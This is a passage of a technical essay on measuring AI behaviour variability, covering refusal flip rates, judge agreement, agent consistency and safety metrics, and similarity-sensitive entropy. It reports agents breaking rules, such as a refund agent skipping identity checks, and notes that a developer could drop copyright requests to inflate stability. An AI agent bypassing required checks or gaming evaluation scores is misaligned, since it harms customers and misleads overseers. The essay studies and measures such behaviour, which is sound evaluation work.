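When one label is rare, kappa can be modest even if agreement is very high. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), two judges agreed on 95.2% of labels for unsafe compliance, but kappa was 0.67, which implies that they would have agreed on about 85% by chance.

The flip rate depends on the judge. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 32% with the Llama judge and 27.3% with Claude. When Larsen kept only the responses on which both judges agreed, the average flip rate for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen warns against treating this drop as judge error, because the filter can discard real changes in borderline responses and keep mistakes that both judges made.

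### Copyright and other topics

Instability varied greatly by topic. The 112 requests about copyright had an average index of 0.57, and 89% of them were unstable. The average was 0.82 for misinformation, 0.86 for hacking and 0.99 for self-harm, where no request was unstable. Larsen suggests that the model was trained clearly on self-harm but doesn't consistently treat reproducing copyrighted text as harmful. A developer who doesn't consider copyright a safety matter could drop the copyright requests and report a much more stable model.

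The requests came without topic labels, so Larsen assigned approximate ones afterwards by searching for keywords, and 292 requests matched no specific topic. The self-harm result rests on only 15 requests. The topic figures imply about 100 unstable requests on copyright, 26 on hacking and 6 on misinformation. Their sum, 132, exceeds the highest overall total that Larsen reports for any model, which is about 125. Either some requests fall under two topics or the figures come from different sets of labels. Neither explanation would account for a gap as large as the one between copyright and self-harm.

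Copyright requests also had the highest compliance rate, 45.9%. For every model, requests it complied with more often tended to have a lower index, with rank correlations from −0.47 to −0.70. Larsen interprets this as models responding inconsistently to borderline requests. But part of the correlation is arithmetic, because refusal is usually the most common label. If a model refuses a request most of the time but complies 10% of the time, the index for that request can't exceed 0.9.

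### Larger models

Less direct evidence from larger models supports the same conclusion. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and two small models on about 225 risky prompts. Failures included harmful and incoherent responses. In three runs per prompt at temperature 0, 81.7% of prompt–model pairs had no failures, and about 14.4% of all runs failed. These figures imply that pairs with at least one failure failed in about 79% of their runs, and that only 6% to 12% of all pairs had both passing and failing runs. Larsen's average flip rate at temperature 0, from five runs and three labels, is in the same range.

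Broadwater stresses failures that three runs miss. When each prompt was run up to 100 times, some prompts that had looked safe failed occasionally, and the estimated failure rates usually settled only after 20 to 50 runs. Models with similar scores on the short test differed by up to a factor of two on the long one. A label can therefore have low entropy even when models differ enough to matter to a developer serving millions of requests.

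Frontier models can be very consistent about whether they refuse. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) put 141 biology requests to 19 models, most of them frontier models, five times each at a temperature of 0.7. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, two successive versions of Anthropic's model, gave the same refusal verdict in 697 of 703 matched trials. The two versions produced their responses separately, so there would have been many more mismatches if verdicts varied much between runs. The consistency may not come from the model itself. Nearly all the refusals by Anthropic's models cited safety policy, and Weidener and colleagues think a few standard refusal templates, or a filter outside the model, could explain this.

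Models also keep refusing fairly consistently at high temperatures. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models of up to 27 billion parameters, using settings that exclude the least likely tokens. When a model refused a prompt at temperature 0, it still gave a coherent refusal 91.9% of the time at temperature 2. The figure ranged from 84% to 98% across models.

Rewording most requests leaves the harm label of the response unchanged, but a sizeable minority are sensitive to wording. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, the median entropy over refusal, partial compliance and full compliance was zero for both GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, yet the label changed at least once in 25 rewordings for about 30% of requests. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* reports that rewording led models to comply unsafely with 5% to 13% of harmful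 requests that they had handled safely in their original form, and to refuse 6% to 18% of harmless requests that they had previously answered.

In both large and small models, most requests get one label nearly every time, and a minority account for most of the variation. It is less certain that the gap between texts and labels is as wide in large models, because the direct comparisons by Larsen and by Zhang and colleagues used models of at most 12 billion parameters.

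### Grades of help and harm

Partial answers matter at least as much for frontier models. At the most dangerous of *RefusalBench*'s three risk levels, nine of 18 frontier models refused fewer than half of the requests but partly complied with at least 10%. At this level, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview partly complied in 64.3% of its responses, complied fully in 16.2% and refused, directly or indirectly, in 17.0%. If partial answers count as compliance, its refusal rate is 17% and the entropy over the two labels, "refused" and "not refused", is 0.66 bits. If they count as refusals, the rate is 81% and the entropy is 0.70 bits. The entropy barely changes, although the most likely label switches from "not refused" to "refused".

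Finer grades are harder to apply consistently. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, had six large models judge how models respond to pressure, such as an instruction to leave ethical considerations out of their reasoning. The judges' agreement, measured by a multi-rater kappa, was 0.90 on whether a model resisted or complied but only 0.41 on which of three kinds of compliance it showed. These were not harmful requests in the usual sense, but grading partial compliance is a similar task.

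Weidener and colleagues report that their judges almost never disagreed about whether a response was a refusal. Their argument rests on 257 cases in which all three judges chose different levels on a five-level scale. The recorded label was a refusal or a non-response in 256 of them, but this is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because the tie-breaking rule records the most restrictive label. Only two of the five levels count as compliance, so three different labels must include at least one that doesn't. The result would be much the same even if the other two judges had both labelled the response as compliance. A separate check on 150 responses provides better evidence, in which a simple phrase-matching program agreed with the judges on refusal 97.3% of the time.

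Judgements of harm are less reliable than judgements of refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, used two judges to audit 21 open models of up to 72 billion parameters. The judges' estimates of how often models refused harmless requests correlated at 0.99, but their estimates of how often models gave unsafe help correlated at only 0.36. For Llama 3.1 8B, one judge put the unsafe rate at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. The judges disagreed mainly about hedged or indirect help. Many of the rates were close to zero, where a few differing verdicts can change a correlation a lot, but a tenfold difference would matter when estimating risk.

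Grading harm by how usable responses are can change entropy by different amounts for different models. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested four large models on safety questions in Chinese. It found that 11.1% of Qwen3.5-397B's answers were unsafe and 4.2% were both unsafe and highly actionable. For Kimi-K2.5, the figures were 28.4% and 18.6%. Suppose an observer doesn't know which question comes next. Counting only the highly actionable unsafe answers as harmful, rather than all unsafe answers, then lowers Qwen's entropy from 0.50 to 0.25 bits and Kimi's from 0.86 to 0.69 bits. Kimi's entropy falls less because about two-thirds of its unsafe answers were highly actionable, compared with 38% of Qwen's.

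## What counts as the same behaviour when an AI agent acts over many steps?

A chatbot's reply to a harmful request is one text, so a judge can label it as a whole. An AI agent calls a software tool, reads the result and chooses its next action, sometimes repeating this dozens of times before it finishes. Two runs can therefore match or differ in more ways, such as whether they succeeded, which rules they broke, which actions they took and in what order, how much they cost, and what state they left the world in.

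An action can also be described at different levels of detail. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a benchmark that grades tool use by whether the agent called a tool, which tool it called, and which arguments (inputs such as a refund amount) it supplied. Each level subdivides the classes from the level before. Two runs that both call the refund tool match at the second level but differ at the third if one pays $50 and the other $500.

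### Four runs of one refund request

Suppose an airline's agent handles the same valid refund request in one of four equally likely ways. The airline requires the agent to verify the customer's identity before paying the refund.

| Run | Actions in order | Refund paid? | Rule broken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Look up booking, verify identity, check policy, refund | Yes | No |
| B | Look up booking, check policy, verify identity, refund | Yes | No |
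| C | Look up booking, check policy, refund | Yes | Yes |
| D | Look up booking, verify identity, check policy, decline | No | No |

Runs A and B count as the same behaviour if the analyst records only which actions the agent took, but not if the analyst also records their order. Runs A and C leave the airline's database in the same state, but only C breaks a rule.

| Partition | Classes | Entropy in bits |
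|---|---|---|
| Final state | A, B, C / D | 0.81 |
| Rules broken | A, B, D / C | 0.81 |
| Number of actions | A, B, D / C | 0.81 |
| Set of actions | A, B / C / D | 1.5 |
| Order of actions | A / B / C / D | 2 |

The first two partitions have the same entropy but single out different runs. A developer who tracked only the final state would count C as a success.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, describe a similar case in which an agent skips the identity check because the caller has volunteered a booking reference. The caller is the account holder, so no harm follows, but an impostor who guessed a reference could use the same shortcut. Such cases are one reason they think "failure" has no settled meaning for agents yet.

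### Formulas for consistency

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, contains questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and scores each response against a known answer. They used the 165 questions in its validation set. The second, τ-bench, simulates customer service and counts a run as successful if the final database matches a target. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because another team had found errors in the other 24.

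The paper specifies five runs per task with different random seeds, at temperature 0 for models that let users set it. Any variation in those models should come from rounding and similar effects. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, don't have this setting, so ordinary sampling may add to their variation.

*Outcome consistency* starts from p, the share of a task's runs that succeed, and averages over the T tasks:

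C(outcome) = 1/T × [(2p1 − 1)² + (2p2 − 1)² + … + (2pT − 1)²].

A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if the runs split evenly. Four successes in five runs give a score of 0.36, and three give 0.04. The score equals 1 minus twice the chance that two randomly drawn runs have different results, so it is a rescaled version of the order-2 Tsallis entropy over success and failure.

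Scoring each task separately matters because agents with the same accuracy can differ in how predictable they are on a given task. One agent with 60% accuracy may always succeed on the same 60% of tasks, while another has a 60% chance on every task. If the task is unknown, the entropy over success is 0.97 bits for both agents. Once the task is known, it is zero for the first agent and still 0.97 bits for the second. Their outcome consistencies are 1 and 0.04, respectively.

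An early version of the study used a faulty formula that gave zero to every task whose runs were not unanimous, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard. The old score was therefore the share of unanimous tasks, or 1 minus the flip rate. The corrected formula distinguishes a 4–1 split from a 3–2 split, but its scores are still too high when there are few runs. An agent with an even chance of success on every task should score 0, but it would average 0.20 with five runs per task and 0.33 with three.

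*Trajectory consistency* compares the routes that runs take, in two ways. The first ignores order. It turns each run into a list of shares, one for each type of action, and compares two runs with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If one run has shares P, the other has shares Q, and M is their average, the divergence is

JSD = 1/2 × sum of P log2(P/M) + 1/2 × sum of Q log2(Q/M).

The divergence between two runs is 0 when their shares of each action are identical and 1 when they have no action in common. The score is 1 minus the average divergence over all pairs of runs of the same task, averaged over tasks.

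The second measure accounts for order. It takes the Levenshtein distance between two sequences, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other, and divides it by the length of the longer sequence. The score is again 1 minus the average of these values.

In the refund example, runs A and B score 1 for action types and 0.5 for order, because two of the four positions need replacing. Runs A and C score 0.86 for action types and 0.75 for order, because deleting one action makes them match. Skipping the identity check therefore counts as a smaller change in the order measure than swapping two permitted steps.

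Princeton's *Methodology* describes a slightly different calculation that takes the square root of the divergence, which lowers the action-type score for A and C from 0.86 to 0.63. It also compares only successful runs, on the grounds that failed ones may vary for unrelated reasons.

### Similar actions, varying order, unsteady results

Rabanser and colleagues report a "what but not when" pattern, in which agents choose similar types of action from run to run but vary the order. All 15 agents on the dashboard score higher for action types than for order, by 0.09 to 0.19.

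Part of this pattern follows from the formulas. Each edit adds, removes or replaces one action, so sequences that need few edits must also have similar shares of each action. Under the paper's definition of divergence, the action-type score is never lower than the order score for the same pair of runs. With the square-root version it can be, as runs A and C show. The size of the gap is therefore better evidence than its direction. Rabanser and colleagues interpret the gap as a limit in agents' planning, but an agent that plans well could also produce it by varying the order of steps that can be done in any order.

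The Princeton researchers judge that outcome consistency remains low across all models. Averaged over both benchmarks, the dashboard's scores range from 0.55 to 0.87. Princeton's *Agent* gives GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 62.8% on GAIA, and the matching row of Princeton's *Benchmark* gives it consistency scores of 0.60 for outcome, 0.71 for action types and 0.53 for action order. An outcome score of 0.60 means that the result changed between runs on at least four in ten questions, even if every split was 3–2, the closest possible in five runs. That is far more than the 7.8% of requests whose refusal labels flipped at temperature 0 in Larsen's tests of small chat models.

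Scores are higher on τ-bench, which gives agents fewer possible actions. Three of the dashboard's pages, Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, give these figures:

| Model | Accuracy | Outcome | Action types | Action order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 0.883 | 0.815 |
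| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 0.857 | 0.754 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.761 | 0.760 | 0.613 |

These accuracies match whole numbers of successes out of 78, so they are consistent with three runs of each of the 26 tasks, but not five. The outcome scores are also consistent with three runs, and imply that GPT-5.5 got the same result in all three runs on 21 tasks, GPT-5.2 on 20 and Claude 3 Haiku on 19.

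Claude 3 Haiku comes close to the other two because it fails consistently. On GAIA, an agent with 12.9% accuracy has the same outcome consistency, 0.84, as one with 79.2% accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest this is because larger models have more ways of solving a task. For outcomes, consistent failure could also explain the finding, and they use it to explain why some models are more consistent on harder questions.

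Use of resources such as money, time and tokens has to be measured differently, because grouping runs by the exact amount used would put nearly every run in its own class. Rabanser and colleagues divide the standard deviation of each resource by its mean, average these ratios, and raise e to the negative of that average. GPT-5.5's score of 0.61 on GAIA corresponds to a standard deviation of about half the mean.

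The overall consistency score weights outcomes, trajectories and resources equally. Rabanser and colleagues calculate overall reliability by averaging this score with two others, which measure how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success and how much accuracy the agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or users reword their instructions. Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose steadily.

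### Weighting broken rules by severity

Rabanser and colleagues leave rule-breaking out of overall reliability because rare events barely change an average. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would lose very little. They therefore report safety separately and treat any decline in it as a hard constraint.

The safety score combines how often an agent breaks rules with how badly. A language model, GPT-4o, reads the record of each run and looks for violations, such as incorrect charges or skipped identity checks. Each violation has a weight of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium or 1 for high, and only the most severe violation in a task counts. The formula is

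safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average weight in those tasks).

On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 broke a rule 6.4% of the time, with an average weight of 0.6, which gives a safety score of 0.96. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule 64% of the time and scored 0.55. A developer who looked only at outcome consistency (0.83 against 0.76) would see little of this difference.

Multiplying frequency by severity brings back some of the averaging that the separate score was meant to avoid. The weights treat the most severe violations as only four times as bad as the mildest, so an agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a low-severity violation in 4%. The study also reports the number of violations at each severity level, so readers can still tell the two agents apart.

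The safety score also depends on the boundaries between severity levels. GPT-4o rates severity from 0 to 10. Its instructions call ratings of 6 to 8 high and give the exposure of personal data as an example, but the scoring rule counts them as medium. If an agent's only violations were rated 7 and occurred in 5% of tasks, its safety score would be 0.975 under the scoring rule and 0.95 if they counted as high.

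### Whether a different route matters

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics involve subjective choices and that reliability could be divided up in other ways. They also answer the objection that consistency isn't always desirable. For example, a brainstorming tool that gave the same ideas every time would be useless, and an agent that can reach a good result by several routes may cope better when one is blocked.

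They reply that varied routes make agents harder to audit. A coding agent may edit the login form first on one run and write the tests first on another. Both versions may work, but the variation makes the changes harder to review, and harder to undo if something goes wrong. Different routes can also fail in different ways. Where flexibility matters more than auditing, they suggest leaving trajectory consistency out of the score.

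The auditing argument is a good reason to record the steps an agent took, but a weaker reason to count every change in their order as different behaviour. An auditor of the refund agent needs to know whether verification came before payment, which is true of A and B but not C. A partition based on that question would put A and B together, whereas the edit distance puts A closer to C than to B.

### Scoring and the incoherence of errors

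In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) study the related question of whether a model makes the same errors each time. They run a model repeatedly on each task and split its average error into squared bias, which is the error of the model's average behaviour, and variance, which is the spread around that average. Their measure, *error-incoherence*, is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its errors come entirely from inconsistency.

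Entropy can be calculated from a list of outcomes alone, but measuring bias also requires a correct answer. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues use the correct option. For coding tasks, they record which unit tests (small automatic checks) each attempt passes and measure the distance from passing them all. Open-ended safety questions have no such target, so for these they report only how much the embeddings of the answers vary.

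The choice of score can change an agent's measured error-incoherence. Suppose a coding agent always passes exactly one of two tests and is equally likely to pass either. If each test is scored separately, the agent's mean squared error is 0.5, of which 0.25 is squared bias and 0.25 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.5. If the agent is scored only on whether its code passes both tests, it fails every time and its error-incoherence is 0.

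Hägele and colleagues found that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, across all the tasks and frontier models they measured. Three different formulas for bias and variance gave similar patterns, which is good evidence that the trend doesn't depend on the formula. But researchers using any of these formulas still have to choose what the score should record, so equal incoherence on a coding task and a multiple-choice test needn't mean the model is equally erratic on both.

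## Does measuring degrees of similarity remove the dependence on categories?

A partition treats two behaviours as either the same or completely different. With the labels "refuse", "partial" and "comply", a partial answer is no closer to full compliance than a refusal is, and an analyst who thinks it should be can only merge it into one of the other two classes. Ecologists have a similar problem with species. *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (Leinster and Meckes, 2015) points out that a meadow of ten very different plants seems more diverse than one of ten grasses, yet entropy over species is the same for both if the proportions match. In 2012 Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold proposed measures of diversity that use a *similarity kernel*, a table that gives the similarity of each pair of outcomes as a number from 0 to 1.

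### Entropy with a similarity kernel

Call the table K, and let Kij be the similarity of outcomes i and j. Every outcome has similarity 1 to itself. The *typicality* of an outcome is its average similarity to a random run of the system:

(Kp)i = Ki1 p1 + Ki2 p2 + … + Kin pn.

*Similarity-sensitive entropy* uses typicality where Shannon's formula has the probability inside the logarithm:

HK = p1 log2(1/(Kp)1) + p2 log2(1/(Kp)2) + … + pn log2(1/(Kp)n).

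An outcome is therefore surprising only if it is unlike most of what the system does.

Suppose a model refuses, partly helps and complies with equal probability, and similarity halves at each step along that scale. Partial help then has similarity 1/2 to each of the other labels, and refusing has similarity 1/4 to complying. The typicality of a refusal is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3 = 0.58, compliance has the same value, and partial help has (1/2 + 1 + 1/2)/3 = 0.67. The entropy is

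2/3 × log2(1/0.583) + 1/3 × log2(1/0.667) = 0.518 + 0.195 = 0.71 bits,

compared with 1.58 bits for sharp classes.

A partition is the special case in which two outcomes have similarity 1 if they share a class and 0 if they don't. The typicality of a text is then the total probability of its class, and the formula gives the ordinary entropy over classes. In the locked-car example, the harm partition gives each of the seven harmless texts a typicality of 15/16 and s8 a typicality of 1/16, so the entropy is again 0.34 bits.

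Raising the similarity between any two outcomes never lowers typicality, so it never raises the entropy. The entropy always lies between zero, when all outcomes are fully alike, and the Shannon entropy, when no two are at all alike. The effective number of categories is now 2 to the power of HK. For the three labels, it is 1.64 with the halving kernel and 3 with sharp classes. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026) applies this kind of number to the places in AI-generated images. It wrongly describes the number that ignores similarity as always smaller than the one that accounts for it, when it is always at least as large.

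Equal probabilities no longer guarantee the highest entropy. In Leinster and Meckes's example, a pond has two very similar frog species and one newt species, and diversity should be highest when newts make up roughly half of the animals. For the three labels, entropy is highest, at 0.74 bits, when a model refuses 40% of the time, partly helps 20% and complies 40%.

### Smoother boundaries

The judge that matched bridge lengths up to 10 metres apart gave the answers 300, 310 and 320 an entropy of zero or 0.92 bits, depending on their order. If similarity instead halves with every 10 metres of difference, the three lengths have the same kernel as the three labels, and the entropy is 0.71 bits in any order. Under this graded rule, small changes in the answers also make only small changes in the entropy. If two equally likely answers move from 10 metres apart to 11, the entropy rises from 0.42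 to 0.45 bits, whereas under the judge's 10-metre cutoff it jumps from 0 to 1 bit.

A kernel can also stop an analyst from inflating entropy by splitting classes. Recording the millisecond at which each response finished added about 10 bits to the Shannon entropy. It adds nothing to the similarity-sensitive entropy if the kernel ignores the timestamp, because that measure doesn't change when an outcome is split into copies the kernel treats as identical.

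### Merging outcomes without losing the kernel

An analyst who merges outcomes into classes needs new similarities between those classes. Miller (2026), in *Similarity-Sensitive Entropy under Representation Change and Inference*, derives them from the similarities between the original outcomes. In the *induced kernel*, the similarity of two different classes is the highest similarity between a possible member of one and a possible member of the other.

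Merging refusals with partial answers leaves a class of probability 2/3 and compliance with probability 1/3. Compliance had similarity 1/4 to refusing and 1/2 to partial help, so its similarity to the merged class is 1/2. The typicalities are 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 5/6 for the merged class and 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3 for compliance, and the entropy is

2/3 × log2(6/5) + 1/3 × log2(3/2) = 0.175 + 0.195 = 0.37 bits.

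If the analyst had forgotten to apply the kernel and treated the two remaining classes as completely different, the entropy would have been 0.92 bits. Merging would then seem to have raised it from 0.71 bits, although the new labels contain less information than the old ones.

By Miller's *data-processing* theorem, relabelling can't raise similarity-sensitive entropy if every pair of new labels is at least as similar as the behaviours behind them. The proof is that each run's new label is then at least as similar to any other run's label as the original behaviours were to each other, so no run's typicality can fall. Here typicality rises from 0.58 to 0.83 for refusals, from 0.67 to 0.83 for partial answers and from 0.58 to 0.67 for compliance. The induced kernel has the lowest similarities that meet the theorem's condition, so it keeps as much entropy as that condition allows.

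Miller argues that a kernel specifies which differences matter for a task, and that relabelling the behaviour doesn't change the task. On this view, a fall in entropy after relabelling measures how many of those differences the new labels lose. Shannon's rule about merging classes is a special case, because classes that start out completely different remain so under the induced kernel.

Taking the highest similarity is a cautious rule that works badly with noisy labels. Suppose a system refuses or complies with equal probability and a judge gets 2% of the labels wrong at random. Either label could have come from either behaviour, so the induced kernel gives the two labels a similarity of 1 and the entropy falls from 1 bit to zero. Yet the label provides 0.86 bits of information about what the system did. Miller accepts this result because the rule counts a difference as preserved only if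 the labels guarantee it. For real judges, which make mistakes, the rule brings back the kind of jump that kernels were supposed to remove.

Averaging the similarities instead avoids that collapse, but it makes a merged class less than fully similar to itself. In the three-label example, merging refusals with partial answers would then lower the entropy only from 0.713 to 0.711 bits. Even if the log used one label for everything, the entropy would be 0.71 bits, because the average similarity would still reflect differences among the behaviours given that label.

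### Kernel Language Entropy

*Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) applies graded similarity to language models with a different formula. Semantic entropy treats "apple" as equally different from "granny smith" and "house". Two models that each spread their answers evenly over three meanings therefore get the same score, even if one model's answers are closely related and the other's are unrelated.

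Their method samples ten answers and has an entailment model compare each pair in both directions. Entailment scores 1, neutral 0.5 and contradiction 0, and the sum of the two scores is the strength of the link between the answers. A *heat kernel* turns this network into a table of similarities. It treats each answer as a point that can pass heat along its links, and two answers are similar if heat from one reaches the other within a time t. The method then rescales the table so that its diagonal sums to 1 and computes the *von Neumann entropy*, which is the Shannon entropy of the table's eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue is the share of the variation along one independent direction.

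If ten sampled answers have no links between them, the ten eigenvalues are equal and the entropy is 3.32 bits. If all ten answers are identical, only one eigenvalue is nonzero and the entropy is zero. Nikitin and colleagues prove that semantic entropy is a special case of this measure. When the table has one uniform block for each meaning and zeros elsewhere, each block contributes a single nonzero eigenvalue equal to the probability of that meaning.

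The von Neumann formula and Leinster and Cobbold's formula give different results for the same similarities. With the halving kernel and three equally likely labels, the first gives 1.32 bits and the second 0.71. A reader therefore needs to know both the formula and the kernel.

Nikitin and colleagues tested how well the score picks out wrong answers in 60 combinations of model and dataset. Averaged over the five datasets, the heat-kernel version had an AUROC of 0.79 for both Llama 2 70B Chat and Falcon 40B Instruct, compared with 0.70 and 0.75 for semantic entropy. In *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025), an entropy based on a kernel over text embeddings also beat semantic entropy and other standard measures in almost all cases. However, it needs a good embedding model, which may not exist for every language.

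Later comparisons suggest that graded similarity is useful, but they provide weaker support for Kernel Language Entropy's formula. In the study by McCabe and colleagues, Kernel Language Entropy shared the top rank with two estimates of the number of meanings. *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) reports a newer test on five models and six datasets, in which one of those estimates ranked first and Kernel Language Entropy fell outside the top three. The top-ranked estimate also uses graded similarities, taken from an entailment model, so its success does not support the use of sharp classes.

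Hoche and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of how much the similarities and the formula each matter, because they changed them separately. Their trained judge raised mean AUROC from 0.68 to 0.76 for the heat-kernel method and from 0.61 to 0.73 for semantic entropy. Semantic entropy, which uses sharp classes, therefore did better with the trained judge than the heat-kernel method did without it. The judge also narrowed the gap between the two methods from 0.07 to 0.03.

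*Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) argues that heat kernels make the score hard to interpret and may lose information, and it reports better results from using the pairwise similarities directly. McCabe and colleagues agree that kernels are harder to interpret, but they ranked the paper's method below Kernel Language Entropy, so its claim of better performance is doubtful. All of these tests measure how well a score detects wrong answers, not whether the similarities match the differences that a developer or user cares about.

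### Choosing the scale

A kernel needs a rule for how fast similarity falls with distance. *Representational Rényi heterogeneity* (2019) gives the common form e^(−uD), where D is the distance between two outcomes and u is a scaling factor that the analyst is free to choose. For the three equally likely labels, u determines the similarity between neighbours:

| Similarity between neighbouring labels | Entropy in bits |
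|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 1.40 |
| 0 | 1.58 |

The analyst can therefore get any value from zero to the Shannon entropy without changing the labels, their order or their probabilities. Leinster's book *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) illustrates the same effect with three points that form a long thin triangle, two of them close together. As the scale grows, their effective number rises from about one to about two and then about three.

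The scale can also change which of two systems is less predictable. Suppose one model refuses half the time and partly helps half the time, while another refuses 80% of the time and complies 20%. With sharp classes, the first model has the higher entropy, 1 bit compared with 0.72 for the second. With the halving kernel, the second has the higher entropy, 0.45 bits compared with 0.42, because refusing and complying are further apart on the scale than refusing and partly helping.

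In Kernel Language Entropy, the time t sets the scale. If the entailment model finds two answers neutral in both directions, their entropy is 0.99 bits at t = 0.1, 0.53 at t = 1 and 0.13 at t = 2. Nikitin and colleagues warn that the entropy falls quickly to zero when t is large. They suggest choosing a value that avoids this, or one that best detects errors on a set of test questions. Either method may produce a good error detector, but neither determines how different two answers are for someone who has to act on them.

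### When learning a fact raises entropy

Learning a fact can raise Shannon entropy in a particular case, but never on average. This follows from *concavity*, which means that the entropy of a mixture of distributions is at least the average entropy of its parts. Similarity-sensitive entropy is not concave for some kernels.

Suppose an analyst gives partial help a similarity of 0.8 to both refusing and complying, but treats those two as completely different. A model partly helps half the time, refuses a quarter of the time and complies a quarter of the time. Partial help has a typicality of 0.9 and the other two labels 0.65, so the entropy is 0.39 bits. The analyst then learns whether the response was partial. If it was, the entropy is zero. If it wasn't, refusing and complying are equally likely and the entropy is 1 bit. The average is 0.5 bits, so the analyst should expect this information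 to increase the entropy. The increase occurs because refusing and complying were typical mainly through their similarity to partial help, and ruling it out leaves only two completely different responses.

That kernel is a little odd, since we might expect two things that both closely resemble a third to resemble each other. *GAIT* (Gallego, Vani and colleagues, 2019), which brought Leinster and Cobbold's entropy to machine learning, conjectured that the entropy is concave whenever the kernel meets two conditions. One is that the similarity of A and C must be at least the similarity of A and B times that of B and C. The example violates this condition. The other, positive definiteness, is a standard requirement for kernels.

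Miller disproved the conjecture with a kernel for 18 outcomes, where one central outcome has similarity 0.2 to each of the other 17, and those 17 have similarity 0.045 to one another. With this kernel, the increase in expected entropy can be tiny. Suppose the central outcome has probability 0.95 and the others share the rest equally. Learning a fact that is equally likely to raise that probability to 1 or lower it to 0.9 then increases the expected entropy by about 0.00003 bits. The failure matters more for a kernel like the one with 0.8, which an analyst could easily write down without noticing the problem.

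For some kernels the entropy is concave, so a test cannot raise it on average. Miller proves this for outcomes on a line whose similarity falls exponentially with distance, which includes the halving kernel. It also holds for partitions, because they give Shannon entropy. An analyst who wants to measure how much a test reduces uncertainty should use one of these kernels or check for concavity first, because otherwise an informative test could get a negative score.

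### Stating the purpose

Defenders of kernels don't claim that the choice disappears. Leinster and Meckes call the kernel that corresponds to sharp classes the "naive model", because it assumes that different species have nothing in common. An analyst who reports ordinary entropy over labels makes the same assumption, usually without saying so. Miller describes similarity as how interchangeable two states are for the task at hand, and treats the kernel as part of the model. On this view, having to write down the kernel is an advantage, because readers can then see its purpose and dispute it.

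The copyrighted passage in Larsen's data drew 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 full compliances, and people could disagree about how similar these responses are. A rights holder might give partial answers a similarity of 0.9 to compliance and 0.1 to refusal, since even a few copied paragraphs do harm. A developer who cares only about complete copies might reverse the two numbers. If both treat refusal and compliance as completely different, the entropy is 0.93 bits for the rights holder and 0.62 for the developer. Sharp classes gave 1.00 and 0.61, so using degrees of similarity hardly narrows the disagreement, but it lets each of them say how strongly they hold their view.

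This reply is convincing for a small table of similarities that someone filled in with a use in mind. It is much weaker for Kernel Language Entropy, where the similarities come from an entailment model trained for another task and the kernel's scale comes from a rule for avoiding collapse. Publishing the kernel would let others reproduce the entropy figure, but they still wouldn't know which differences between answers anyone had decided were important.

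## Is any partition the correct one?

If one partition were correct regardless of anyone's purpose, nobody would have to decide which differences matter. Candidates include the finest possible description, the partition with the highest entropy rate, and groupings by future behaviour or by meaning.

### The finest description

Even classifying outputs by their exact text ignores some differences. Several token sequences can produce the same text, and the same tokens can arrive at different times, from different processors, after slightly different arithmetic inside the model. Each additional difference recorded can raise the entropy. A complete description would include the motion of every electron in the chips, and nearly all of its entropy would come from heat.

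It is sensible to describe a chatbot's behaviour no more finely than its text, because the user receives nothing else. But this reason depends on what the user needs to know, and choosing the finest description was supposed to make such reasons unnecessary.

The actions of robots and self-driving cars vary continuously, so there is no obvious point at which to stop dividing them into finer categories. Suppose a robot arm is equally likely to stop anywhere along a one-metre rail. Dividing the rail into 8 equal cells gives an entropy of 3 bits. With 16 cells it is 4 bits, and each further halving of the cells adds another bit, without limit. For any smooth distribution, halving the cells adds about one bit once they are small, because the probability is then spread almost evenly within each cell and its two halves are almost equally likely.

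*Differential entropy* removes the part that grows. For a probability density f(x), it is

h = ∫ f(x) log2(1/f(x)) dx,

and the entropy over small cells of width w is about h + log2(1/w). Unlike ordinary entropy, h depends on the units. If the arm stops anywhere along half a metre, h is −1 bit when the analyst measures in metres and 5.6 bits in centimetres. A change of units shifts the figure for every system equally, so comparisons survive it. Other changes of coordinates can reverse them.

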